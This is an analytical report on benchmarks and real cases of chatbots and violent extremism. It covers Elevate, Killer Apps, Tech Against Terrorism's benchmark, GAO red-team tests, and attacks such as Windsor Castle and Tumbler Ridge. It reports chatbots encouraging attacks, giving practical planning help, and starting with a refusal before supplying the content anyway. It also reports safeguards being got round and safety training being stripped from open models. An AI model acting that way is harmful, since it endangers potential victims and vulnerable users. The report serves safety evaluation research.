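An AI judge might also share the weaknesses of the chatbots it scores. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, OpenAI's GPT-5 graded replies from two versions of ChatGPT, one of them also based on GPT-5. If both models treat some flattery as normal politeness, the judge may not mark it down. The researchers collected 2,240 human-graded responses and 1,120 AI-graded ones, so they could check for problems like this. Elevate's reliance on human experts protects it in the same way, if the published scores come from those experts.

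### Earlier tests of extremist content

Two earlier benchmarks, XGUARD and ExtremeAIGC, test what happens when someone deliberately tries to create extremist content. For *XGUARD*, Abishethvarman, Chandna and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,840 prompts designed to provoke harmful output. They objected that existing evaluations often sort replies only as safe or unsafe, even though extremist output ranges from ideological rhetoric to explicit instructions for violence. XGUARD instead grades how severe the output is.

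Windeler and Rice think such tests leave a gap because radicalization is more complicated than asking for propaganda. Unlike a user who asks for a recruitment post, the farmer doesn't know what he wants, and he may never ask for anything that a test of extremist content would include. Windeler and Rice also wanted to learn how a chatbot could help in such a conversation.

Windeler and Rice also identified two other gaps: too few studies of long conversations and limited involvement of experts on violent extremism. For expert checking, they drew on Killer Apps, a test of whether chatbots help plan attacks, covered in The Star's *Study says AI chatbots help plot attacks* (2026). Long simulated conversations were already in use elsewhere. Windeler and Rice mention a similar benchmark on conspiratorial thinking, which found that the course of a conversation mattered. Elevate mostly contributes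 by applying this technique to violent extremism, with people who know the subject writing the standard and judging the results.

Elevate may lack the severity grades that XGUARD had. Rice describes chatbots as failing a scenario or not, the kind of two-way sorting that Abishethvarman and colleagues criticized. A chatbot that agrees too warmly that the ministry hates farmers and one that praises a massacre could both fail, but the second failure is much worse. Separate scores for each criterion would help a little, and a grade for severity would help more.

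### Different kinds of extremism

The foundation published a separate report with the VOX-Pol Institute in November that offers another standard for judging Elevate. According to VOX-Pol's *Upcoming Webinar* (2026), it compares four groups: Salafi-jihadists, who fight in the name of a strict form of Sunni Islam; the violent extreme right; incels and violent misogynists; and networks linked to nihilistic violence, which people pursue for its own sake or for status online. (Incels are men who define themselves by their failure to find a sexual partner, and some blame women for it.)

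The report argues that broad evaluations of AI capabilities will miss important differences. It calls for more detailed evaluations, informed by experts, of how and why particular groups use particular tools. It also makes recommendations to governments, AI developers, content hosts and organizations that bring these parties together, which are separate from those from Elevate.

By that reasoning, Elevate should report its results for each ideology as well as overall. A chatbot might recognize jihadist themes, because companies have spent years filtering them, but miss a misogynist grievance that sounds like an ordinary complaint about dating. An average across ideologies would hide that difference.

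Elevate's first criterion concerns violence motivated by ideology, so it doesn't fit nihilistic violence well. For example, a teenager might want to kill more people than a previous school shooter did, purely so that an online group will admire him. A chatbot that told him he would be famous would be encouraging murder without endorsing any ideology, and judges who applied the criterion literally might have to pass its response. The foundation could solve this by defining ideology broadly or by writing a separate rule for nihilistic violence.

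### The limits Rice acknowledges

Rice acknowledged to Jankowicz the benchmark's main weakness, the disagreement over how much risk is too much. She called Elevate a first conversation about where the boundaries should be, said she did not think her team had got it perfect, and expected to refine it with the Call's community. A failing result on Elevate is therefore best read as the majority opinion of one group of experts, which is still useful when no better standard exists.

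She was less convincing when she said that avoiding this discussion leads to harms like those in Tumbler Ridge and at Florida State University. A debate about what limits chatbots should have might have led to better safeguards, but she offered no evidence that it would have prevented either attack. In the Tumbler Ridge case, Windeler and Rice write that OpenAI did not contact the local police even though its safety team had recommended it. People at the company made that decision. Elevate scores only the chatbot's replies, so a company could get an excellent result and still make the same decision.

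If the foundation changes the scenarios or criteria when it refines the benchmark, it can't directly compare new scores with old ones, and it may be unclear whether chatbots have improved or the test has become easier. But if it keeps everything the same, developers may eventually train their models on the test conversations, and scores could rise without chatbots treating real users any better. The foundation could keep a fixed set of scenarios private for comparisons over time and add new ones in each round.

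## Tests of practical help for attackers

Other researchers pretend to be planning an attack, ask a chatbot for help and record whether it gives any. Their tests start with a user who already wants a weapon, whereas Elevate's simulated users may never want one.

### Why practical help might come first

Someone who asks a chatbot for help with an attack is closer to violence than someone who voices a grievance. A person who asks which stadium entrance will be most crowded, because he means to kill people there, has already got past most of what stops people from becoming violent, and the chatbot's refusal may be one of the last obstacles left. A person who complains about the government would still have many steps to take, and nearly everyone who makes such complaints takes none of them.

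Klempner adds that planning and carrying out an attack takes specialized knowledge, while wanting to cause mass harm does not. If he is right, a chatbot that teaches people how to carry out an attack is more dangerous than one that makes them angrier, because many people are already angry. This argument is persuasive for chemical weapons and large bombs, but much less so for attacks with a car or a kitchen knife, which require hardly any skill.

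Uplift is also easier to measure than ideological escalation. A tester can compare the model's answer with the results of web searches, as Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, describes in *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026). Nobody has a similar standard for how warmly a chatbot may sympathize with an angry man.

Refusing this kind of request also does little harm. Imran Ahmed, head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, argued in IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* that requests like the ones his researchers made call for "an immediate and total refusal." A novelist might find that annoying but can write the book without a working plan. The same refusal could be a poor answer to a farmer who has lost his herd and wants to talk.

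Investigators have also found this kind of use in real cases, including more than 30 counted by Tech Against Terrorism. *Tell me how to make a bomb* (ICCT, 2026) reports that Montreal police arrested a teenager in late August on suspicion of planning a school attack and alleged that the suspect had used AI in the planning. Organized groups use AI too. In *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) reports that former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram told her in interviews that they had begun using AI years ago. Such cases are easier to document than a change in someone's beliefs, because the chat log records what the planner asked and how the chatbot answered. They don't establish that an attacker would have failed without the chatbot.

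### Killer Apps

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) is a nonprofit that studies online harms and campaigns for regulation. It worked with CNN on *Killer Apps*, a study published in March 2026. In November and December 2025, researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland and tested 10 chatbots on 18 scenarios, including school shootings, bombings of religious buildings and assassinations. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* lists the chatbots as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika.

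The researchers gave the chatbots clues about the user's motives, such as racist remarks, antisemitic ideas or incel vocabulary. They also asked for practical help, such as which locations to target and which weapons to use. The study produced 720 responses from ten chatbots.

Eight of the 10 chatbots gave practical help in more than half of their responses. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97% of the time. Only My AI and Claude refused more often than they helped. Claude was the only one that consistently tried to talk the user out of violence, doing so in 76% of responses, and it often added details of a crisis helpline.

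Character.AI encouraged violence in seven cases, once suggesting that the user shoot a health insurance executive. *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* (2026), a news story about the study, takes its headline from another chatbot's sign-off.

*Killer Apps* measures whether chatbots will help an attacker, not uplift, which is how much that help adds to what the attacker could do without AI. The help included school maps and places to buy weapons, much of which a determined attacker could find without AI. Still, it would be badly wrong for a librarian to give a school's floor plan to a boy who had just talked about shooting his classmates, even if the plan was publicly available.

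The study is also fairly small. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* describes its findings as limited in scope and statistical rigor. A chatbot that helped in 40 of 72 responses could plausibly have a true rate anywhere from 44% to 66%, so we can't be confident whether it helps more or less than half the time. The uncertainty is larger than that range suggests, because the 72 responses come from only 18 scenarios and a chatbot that helps with a scenario once may well help with it again. But Windeler and Rice credit the study with extensive expert checking and human scoring, which makes misclassified responses less likely.

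OpenAI objected that the study was flawed. The study does have the weaknesses described above, but they can't explain a gap as wide as the one between Claude and Perplexity. The gap also suggests that a company can build a chatbot that refuses most such requests and still sell it. *Killer Apps* doesn't establish how many harmless questions about guns or schools Claude also refuses.

Laura Kaun, CCDH's head of public affairs, discussed the findings with European child safety workers in May. According to Better Internet for Kids' *Meeting with the Centre for Countering Digital Hate* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI had responded that they were constantly improving their safety features. The tests are a year old, and newer models may well do better.

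Newer models may also do worse. In an earlier CCDH study, researchers posing as 13-year-olds asked ChatGPT about subjects such as self-harm and getting drunk, and 43% of its responses contained harmful content. When they repeated the questions with GPT-5, the next major model, which OpenAI had described as safer, the figure rose to 53%. CCDH says it will test new models as they appear, but as of early December 2026 it does not seem to have published a repeat of *Killer Apps*.

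### The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark

A benchmark that Tech Against Terrorism published on 1 July 2026 comes closer to measuring uplift. Graders compared each model's answer with what a competent person could have gathered from public sources in a similar time. The group's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports that across 27 models, about a third of responses gave an attacker usable help beyond what a web search would easily find.

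The models refused outright in 57% of cases. In another 15%, they began with a refusal but then supplied the content, so a tester who read only the opening words would have counted those answers as safe. About a third of all responses gave uplift, which leaves roughly one in ten that complied to some degree without helping much.

Claude and Falcon3, a model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest. Two models from the French company Mistral ranked near the bottom, along with two versions of other models that third parties had stripped of their safety training. The two altered versions complied with 89% and 100% of requests, but they don't account for the overall result. Even if every answer they gave provided uplift, the other 25 models would still average about 28%, assuming each model answered the same number of questions.

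The one-third figure covers only the 27 models that Tech Against Terrorism chose, 23 of which were open-weight models that anyone can download and run. The rate for a typical user of a popular chatbot might be much higher or lower. The sample for each model was also small. Hadley writes that his team graded nearly 2,500 responses, or about 90 per model, spread over 26 kinds of misuse. That is enough to separate the best models from the worst, but not to rank models with similar results or to say much about how one model handles one kind of request.

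Other choices in the test design probably make the result too low. Each test was a single question in English with no follow-up, and the tests covered only 26 kinds of misuse from a list of 152. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only around a third of those about some other weapons. Hadley concludes that developers built guardrails for the questions they expected.

His organization calls this the first benchmark built specifically for terrorist misuse, but whether it is the first depends on what one counts. XGUARD came out a year earlier. Heath (2026), in *Closing the Gap*, also mentions a 2024 exercise at West Point, the US military academy, that tested five platforms with 2,250 extremism-related requests. Heath describes both as one-off academic projects.

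Tech Against Terrorism released results for more than 130 models in October, and three in five failed. July's figure was a share of responses and October's is a share of models, so comparing them does not show that models got worse over the summer. The October standard was also strict. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026), a model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject.

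A model with a 99.5% chance of refusing or falling short on each question about such subjects would still have a 63% chance of failing a 200-question test, because one full answer is enough to fail. Such a strict standard makes sense because a single complete set of bomb-making instructions could be enough to cause harm.

Every model in the October test that had lost its safety training failed. Kitson (2026) reports in *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests* that one of Meta's models scored 97 in its standard version and about 3 in an altered one. The overall failure rate therefore depends partly on how many altered models the testers included. Meta responded that it tests its systems rigorously and that its terms forbid illegal use. The researchers found no evidence that extremist organizations were using altered models, apart from one extremist chatbot.

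Tech Against Terrorism wants independent safety standards, stronger protection against the removal of safeguards, and limits on the distribution of altered models, but it opposes banning open models. It paid for the original benchmark itself and has offered to help developers build its categories into their testing, so it has some interest in persuading them they need help.

### Is the help any better than a search engine?

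The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found that chatbots' answers can be a problem even when, as critics often object, the information was already online. In spring 2026, its investigators covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November, reports that all four produced feasible attack plans, which the investigators checked through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

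The information was not new, but each chatbot put a plan together in less than 12 hours, which GAO thought would otherwise take weeks or months. Safeguards intervened in every test, but the investigators got around them each time. Claude had done best in *Killer Apps* and was among the safest models in the July benchmark, but a good score against a user who asks once is weak evidence of how a model would handle someone who keeps trying for a whole day.

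GAO's test shows what trained investigators can do, but terrorists may not go to the same trouble. Hadley discusses a skeptical article by Andrew Glazzard and colleagues, who argue that AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do, and that terrorists have historically preferred cheap, simple technology. He agrees with nearly all of their reasoning but thinks it makes one kind of AI more worrying, a downloadable model that someone has stripped of its safeguards and runs on private hardware. He argues that such a model is also cheap and simple to use, and that no company can log the conversations or withdraw access.

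Hadley also makes an argument that supports the foundation's approach. He distinguishes organizations that direct their members to use AI from individuals who radicalize themselves, and says he would place most weight on the individuals. He writes that a model that refuses to give instructions may still settle users' doubts or make them feel that someone takes their project seriously, and that these small effects add up over a long conversation. His own benchmark could not detect this because every conversation in it ended after one answer. He plans to add longer conversations, which would make the two kinds of test more similar.

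### Different extremists, different uses

The foundation's joint report with the VOX-Pol Institute bases its call for more detailed tests on research into how each extremist movement uses AI. Allysa Czerwinsky of the University of Manchester and Stuart Macdonald of Swansea University, who worked on the report, describe part of the evidence in VOX-Pol's *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (2026).

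All four groups in the report used AI to make and edit images and videos. Salafi-jihadist material mostly avoided gore, which might have triggered platform filters, and human faces, which Salafi doctrine forbids depicting. It favored religious and military symbols, such as lions and armed horsemen, often with chants to guide followers' interpretation.

Extreme-right users drew on internet jokes and popular culture. Some put well-known terrorists into cute scenes, such as an image of the Christchurch gunman riding a child's pink bicycle. These pictures usually showed the number of people the terrorist had killed. Some of the visuals the researchers saw had thousands of engagements on platforms such as TikTok. Crude AI-made memes were also common in nihilistic communities.

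A filter for blood and weapons would miss both the lion and the bicycle images. A filter trained on jihadist symbols would still miss the bicycle, which a moderator can recognize only by knowing whose face it shows and what the number means. This is good evidence that image moderation needs specialist knowledge, but weaker evidence about chatbots, because a person who makes propaganda with an image generator isn't having a conversation with it. The case for separate chatbot tests rests more on analogy, though the uneven refusals in Hadley's benchmark also give it some support.

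In the second part of their article, Czerwinsky and Macdonald (2026) recommend that developers test models against the risks particular to each group and publish what they tested in transparency reports and system cards, the documents that describe a model's abilities and safety tests. They also want AI companies and social media platforms to share warning signs routinely, with contributions from outside researchers and people who work in violence prevention. They suggest building on bodies such as the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry group, and the Frontier Model Forum, a group of leading AI developers.

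Publishing the tests would be easy, but running them would take more work than the recommendation suggests, because dividing the responses by group makes each sample smaller. If the roughly 90 responses per model in Hadley's benchmark were split equally among the four groups, each group would have about 23. A model that gave harmful help in 7 of those 23 could have a true rate from 16% to 51%. A useful comparison would need several times as many conversations, and experts on each movement to write and judge them.

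### What the companies' own frameworks cover

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a risk framework, a document that sets out which dangerous abilities the company watches for and what it will do if a model acquires them. These frameworks focus on catastrophic risks, such as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, major cyberattacks and AI that escapes human control. Heath found that none of them treats terrorism and violent extremism as a separate risk area. OpenAI's framework mentions terrorists, but only as possible users of mass-casualty weapons.

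All three companies do forbid terrorism in their usage policies. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 lists extremism as a category of disallowed content, and Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 mentions it as a scenario for red teaming, where testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Neither company defines extremism in its card. Heath found no similar language in Google's card for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Companies also cooperate through GIFCT, where a working group mapped threats from terrorist use of AI and compiled best practices for different types of product (GIFCT, 2025).

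Governments have mostly left out terrorism too. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, but not terrorism. The UK's AI Security Institute tests for criminal misuse but doesn't name terrorism.

There is a reasonable argument for the companies' approach. A framework that can delay a new model's release should probably deal with harms large enough to justify the delay. An engineered virus could kill far more people than a gunman, and a list of every serious crime would be too long to act on. The existing category already covers terrorists who seek such a virus.

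Many terrorists use guns, knives and vehicles, so a model could pass every test on biological weapons and still help someone choose a target for a shooting. Heath wants regular red teaming on terrorism, a system for sharing intelligence about it, and permanent staff working on it in government AI bodies. He consults for OpenAI and Anthropic and runs a startup that works on turning red-teaming results into governance, so he has both relevant experience and a commercial interest in the subject.

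Companies could answer much of the criticism by reporting terrorism as a separate category in every system card, with a definition and a failure rate. Outsiders could then see whether a new model is worse than the last, and companies would not have to change their rules for holding back a model.

### A user who never asks for help

A hypothetical 19-year-old believes the women at his college are laughing at him. Over several evenings, he asks a chatbot why women treat men like him so cruelly, whether life was fairer when women had fewer choices, and whether anyone could blame a man who finally hit back. He doesn't ask for practical help with an attack, such as a weapon, a floor plan or a date.

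*Killer Apps* would not score the chatbot's answers to this user, because it tests for help with locations and weapons and he has asked for neither. Tech Against Terrorism's graders would find no uplift, however sympathetic the chatbot was. The companies' risk frameworks would not cover his case. The chatbot could tell him that women had brought it on themselves and still get full marks on all of these tests.

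In a test like Elevate, the judges would read the same conversation and fail the chatbot for endorsing violence against women. But they would not learn how it treats a calm user who mentions no grievance and asks for bomb-making instructions, so a company that wants to know about both users has to run both tests. If the 19-year-old decides to attack someone with a kitchen knife, he will not need any of the help that the practical tests measure.

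## Whether chatbots cause violence or accompany people already heading there

If the 19-year-old attacks someone, police may find months of chatbot conversations about women on his laptop. The chatbot may have talked him into the attack, or he may have already been moving toward violence and told the chatbot because he told it everything. A benchmark can't show which happened, because that depends on what he would have done without the chatbot.

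### The skeptical view

Skeptics think an attacker who used a chatbot was probably heading toward violence anyway. Attackers plan with whatever tools are common, and chatbots are now common. People don't usually conclude from a bomber's search history that Google made him a bomber. With a billion weekly users, ChatGPT reaches about one person in eight worldwide, so about 12 of every 100 attackers would be users even if it had no effect. The number would be higher in countries where most young people use it.

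Skeptics can also point out that some attackers had a motive before they used a chatbot, and that users rarely turn violent. In *You Talkin’ to Me?*, Allen (2025) compares chatbots with films and novels that have featured in famous crimes. John Hinckley Jr. shot President Reagan after becoming obsessed with *Taxi Driver* and Jodie Foster, who acted in it, but none of the film's many other viewers shot a president. Allen adds that research has not found that violent video games make the average player more violent, and that the same may be true of chatbots.

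The rarity of attacks among chatbot users doesn't rule out that chatbots cause some of them. Most smokers never get lung cancer, yet smoking causes most cases of it. If one person in ten million would commit an attack each year without chatbots, and using one doubled the risk, a billion users would commit 200 attacks a year instead of 100, even though almost all of them would still be harmless.

Allen doesn't find rarity very reassuring either. Unlike a film, which is the same for every viewer, a chatbot adapts to its users and can confirm their existing fears. He thinks a chatbot is far more likely than *Taxi Driver* to push someone toward violence, but doesn't estimate how likely.

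### What the main cases show

For each attack, it helps to ask what the person wanted before the chats, whether the chatbot encouraged violence and whether it gave practical help. The table shows how much is publicly known about five of these attacks.

| Attack | Intent before the chats | Encouragement | Practical help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windsor Castle, December 2021 | Established in court | Established, along with some discouragement | Little sign of any |
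| Las Vegas, January 2025 | Unclear | No public sign of it | Police say he used ChatGPT to plan |
| Florida State University, April 2025 | Unclear | Alleged | Alleged |
| Pirkkala, May 2025 | Unclear | Unknown | He sought it, but the answers are not public |
| Tumbler Ridge, February 2026 | Unclear | Alleged | Alleged |

### Windsor Castle

On Christmas Day 2021, a police officer found 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. He pleaded guilty to three offenses, one under the Treason Act, and received a nine-year sentence that began in a secure hospital.

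The judge set out the dates in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023). Chail told a psychiatrist that he had formed the plan in early 2021, mainly to avenge the 1919 massacre of Indians at Amritsar. That spring he applied for security and military jobs, partly to get close to the royal family. He bought the crossbow on 9 November, more than three weeks before he joined Replika, a companion chatbot app, on 2 December.

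The chatbot did not give Chail the idea for the attack. Gizmodo reported that prosecutors claimed he hadn't decided to act until he told his Replika companion, Sarai, but that is hard to reconcile with his earlier preparations. The judge concluded that the idea came before Chail's mental illness, although he accepted that Chail was psychotic by the day of the attack.

Sarai did encourage him. Varga reports that the pair exchanged about 5,000 messages, which would average more than 200 a day. When Chail said he was an assassin, Sarai replied that it was impressed, and it later called his plan to kill the Queen "very wise," according to The New Daily (2023). Three days before the attack, he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and Sarai reassured him that this would be all right.

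A psychiatrist for the prosecution thought these supportive replies may have reinforced Chail's intentions. This opinion deserves some weight, since the prosecution had little to gain from blaming the software. Chail also told one of his own doctors that the hope of joining Sarai after death was quite a big motive. That hope was partly new, but he had heard a female voice since childhood and came to believe the voice was Sarai.

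Two weeks before the attack, Sarai also told Chail that his purpose was to live. He told police that he remembered this while hiding in the castle grounds, realized he was not a killer and gave himself up. The judge accepted that this was why he abandoned the plan.

### Las Vegas and Pirkkala

The Las Vegas case fits the skeptical view better. On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army Green Beret, shot himself just before his vehicle exploded outside the Trump hotel. Police said he had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack. In notes explaining his reasons, he called the explosion a "wake up call" for the country and wrote about comrades he had lost and people he had killed, according to Fortune's *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT* (2025).

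OpenAI said in a statement quoted by Scripps News that ChatGPT had given the soldier behind the Las Vegas Cybertruck attack publicly available information and warned him against illegal activities. There is no public sign that he discussed his grievances with it. However, *Questions grow about soldier's Tesla Cybertruck attack at Trump Las Vegas hotel* (Bussey, 2025) reported that the final police report left his motive unclear. According to The Black Vault, the Defense Department also classified his manifesto, which might explain more.

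The Finnish case involved longer use of AI. On 20 May 2025, a 16-year-old boy stabbed three girls at a school in Pirkkala. *Prompted to Harm* (Solea, 2025) describes how, before the attack, he sent a newspaper a manifesto allegedly written with ChatGPT's help. According to GNET, he wrote in it that girls were easier targets and that the idea of hurting them felt pleasant. GNET adds that he was not an avowed incel.

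A court convicted him of three attempted murders. After an evaluation found that he was not criminally responsible, the health authority ordered psychiatric treatment. Police had found hundreds of searches using AI, including some about mass killings and school shootings, according to MCAC's *School stabber convicted of three counts of attempted murder*, which relays reporting by the Finnish broadcaster Yle.

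AI Incident Database's *AI search technology* distinguishes the manifesto's claim that he used ChatGPT from the court reporting, which describes his searches only as involving AI. Whether or not the chatbot was ChatGPT, his questions show what he wanted to know, and its answers would show whether it encouraged him, discouraged him or did neither. Varga puts the preparation at six months, long enough for a chatbot to do any of these.

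### Florida State University

A published exchange from the Florida case resembles one of Elevate's expression scenarios. On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed two people and injured five others at Florida State University. Phoenix Ikner, the man charged with the shooting, had been upset about a failed attempt to date someone. He asked ChatGPT what the point of life was when everybody saw him as a bug, and ChatGPT tried to console him. He then asked how the country would react to a shooting at the university.

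WKMG (2026), a local television station that obtained the transcripts from court documents, wrote that this question appeared to set off the plan. In this exchange, at least, Ikner raised the idea of a shooting himself. ChatGPT's attempt to console him was a reasonable reply to someone in despair. Its answer to the question about a shooting matters more, as does whether it connected that question with what he had just said about his life.

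Florida's attorney general opened an investigation of OpenAI in April 2026. In August, a survivor of the Florida State University shooting sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in federal court (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). In another case, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the shooting. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss that case, arguing that it couldn't have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

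A widow whose husband died in the attack has argued that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). None of these legal arguments depends on whether Ikner would have attacked without ChatGPT. OpenAI could win on the ground that it had no duty to warn, even if ChatGPT influenced him.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old woman killed her mother and brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at a school before shooting herself, according to Chiang (2026), in *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*. Authorities say she had spent months using ChatGPT to plan the attack.

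OpenAI had flagged her account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence. It banned the account but did not contact police, because its reviewers "did not identify credible and imminent planning," as quoted in AsiaOne's *US prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). After the shooting, the company discovered she had opened a second account. It has since changed its rules and says it would now refer the banned account to police.

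Families of the victims filed seven lawsuits, and 30 more plaintiffs, including teachers and students at the school, sued in September. Later that month, the province sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that safety staff recommended contacting police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. That allegation relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026).

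Less is certain about what ChatGPT told her. Varga calls this the clearest case of a chatbot working as an environment instead of a tool, but he bases this on the lawsuits. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT used its memory feature to track her grievances over months and expressed empathy much like a friend. In a 90-page complaint, plaintiffs also allege that ChatGPT wrote violent stories for her, according to Global News' *ChatGPT allegedly wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter*.

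Lawyers choose the passages that help their clients, so the complete logs would be much better evidence. When the province's attorney general announced the lawsuit, she said OpenAI had refused to give the province the logs (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). Full logs might show that the shooter already had a plan when she came to the chatbot, or that her first messages were about something else.

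The lawsuits also combine two claims about cause. The first is that ChatGPT made her more likely to attack. The second is that police could have stopped her if OpenAI had warned them, which could be true even if the chatbot had no influence on her. Under the second claim, her conversations gave OpenAI a chance to help prevent the attack, which no company would have had if she had written the same things in a paper diary.

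### Cases that suggest a chatbot shaped the motive

In some other cases, the chatbot seems to have been only a planning tool. For example, Israeli prosecutors charged a 16-year-old from Tira with an attempted terrorist attack after he consulted ChatGPT, according to the AI Incident Database. The man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs also used a chatbot for technical research.

A French case bears more directly on the foundation's concern. According to OECD's *French Teen Used ChatGPT to Plan Terrorist Attacks* (2025), an AI-generated summary, police in Sarthe arrested a 17-year-old for planning terrorist attacks, and he and his lawyer said ChatGPT had influenced both his radicalization and his planning. Allen describes the foiled plot as jihadist, and in December 2025 he considered this and Chail's the only two potential cases of chatbot radicalization with a political side. The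 teenager knows best what influenced him, but as a defendant he also has good reason to shift some of the blame to ChatGPT.

The motive in another of Allen's cases could not have existed without a chatbot. Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old with a long history of mental illness, had become deeply attached to a ChatGPT persona he called Juliet. He believed that OpenAI had murdered her, and he wanted revenge. Police shot him dead a week later, after he wielded a knife. If he had never used ChatGPT, he might have become fixated on something else because of his illness.

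Allen also describes Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his 83-year-old mother in Connecticut because he believed she was spying on him and had tried to poison him. His AI companion allegedly fed this paranoia. According to OECD's *Teen Uses ChatGPT to Plan Family Murders in Massachusetts* (2026), another AI-generated summary, prosecutors accuse a 17-year-old of murdering his mother and younger brother after using ChatGPT to generate violent scenarios. They say ChatGPT influenced him.

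None of these three cases appears to involve a political or religious cause, so they are not examples of radicalization to violence as the foundation studies it. The evidence that chatbots can shape a motive is stronger for delusions than for extremism. American prosecutors who wrote to AI companies in December about gun violence also had trouble finding examples. Two of the three cases they cited were suicides, which Allen warns have different causes from homicides.

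### What a list of cases can show

Tech Against Terrorism tracks publicly known cases in which violent extremists or mass attackers used AI for practical help. By July 2026, it had recorded more than 30 cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and more than 70 deaths.

The list shows that attackers and plotters use AI and that the problem isn't confined to one company. Investigators can also study each case for missed warnings. But the death total includes everyone killed in attacks where AI played some part, whether or not AI caused the deaths. If a chatbot saved a gunman an afternoon of searching, the total would still include all of his victims.

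The definition also limits the tracker's use as evidence about motive. It covers practical assistance, so the tracker could leave out someone a chatbot encouraged for months but never helped with a plan.

The biggest gap is the lack of a comparison group. To learn whether chatbot users are more likely to attack, a researcher needs four numbers: how many attackers used chatbots, how many didn't, and the same two numbers for people who never attacked anyone. The tracker includes only some of the attackers who used chatbots. As more people use chatbots and more police forces ask for chat logs, the list will grow even if the risk for each user stays the same or falls.

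It also doesn't include people whom a chatbot talked out of violence. If a man tells a chatbot that he wants to hurt his boss and then calms down, he will not be in the news. Chail's surrender is a rare public example, and people know about it only because he had already reached the castle.

### What evidence of cause would look like

Saying that a chatbot caused an attack means that, without the chatbot, the attack would not have happened, would have happened later, or would have hurt fewer people. Philosophers and statisticians call this alternative the counterfactual. Researchers have to approximate it because nobody can rerun a person's life without the chatbot.

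One approach is to put a person's complete chat logs on a timeline with everything else known about them. If a man's early messages are about loneliness, the chatbot is the first to blame immigrants, and he starts looking for a weapon a month later, the chatbot is a plausible cause. If he buys the weapon first, as Chail did, the chatbot can't be the source of the idea. Even the first pattern would not prove that the chatbot was the cause, because he might have been reading an extremist forum during the same month.

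Another approach is to compare attackers with similar people who never attacked anyone, matched for traits such as age, isolation, mental illness and time spent on extremist sites. If 40 of 100 attackers had confided in a chatbot, compared with 38 of 100 similar people, the chatbot probably made little difference. If only 15 of the similar people had, there would be good reason to suspect that the chatbot contributed. The researchers would have to count only conversations from before the first sign of a plan, because attackers who used a chatbot for planning would otherwise inflate the attackers' total.

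Varga calls for studies that follow users over time, because most of the current evidence consists of case studies written after an attack. Such studies would avoid relying on cases that are already famous. But violence is too rare for them to measure directly. To reliably detect a doubling of risk from one in a million to two in a million, researchers would need more than 20 million people in each group. A realistic study would have to measure something more common, such as whether people come to approve of violence.

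Research on social media has faced the same difficulty, and its findings give some support to both sides. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) found that a small group of people who already had high levels of racial or gender resentment did most of the viewing of these channels. They usually reached the videos through subscriptions and outside links, and YouTube's recommendations rarely led other people there. This looks much more like accompanying people who were already resentful than converting others.

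*Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2021) found that when anti-refugee posts increased on Facebook in Germany, attacks on refugees rose more in towns where more people used social media. The link weakened during internet and Facebook outages, which suggests that the platform itself contributed to the violence. Researchers might be able to use chatbot outages in a similar way, although an outage of a few hours would reveal little about an attachment that took months to form.

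These results may not apply to chatbots. Social media can introduce an angry person to other angry people, who may praise or join him. A chatbot can't connect him with other people, but it can talk with him for as many hours as he wants.

### Whether a chatbot can contribute without being the only cause

People can worry about chatbots without claiming that they turn peaceful users into attackers. In HSToday's *The Three-Vector Problem in Counterterrorism and Targeted Violence Prevention*, Varga writes that chatbots may speed up movement along "a pathway that already exists." Allen likewise thinks a chatbot is unlikely to radicalize anyone single-handedly but may compound vulnerabilities a person already has. Both positions are close to the skeptical view, and the remaining disagreement is about whether chatbots make any difference to people already at risk.

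This position is sensible, since violence almost always has several causes. But it is easy to defend without evidence, because anything an attacker did beforehand might have contributed a little. It can be tested only if someone specifies what would have been different without the chatbot.

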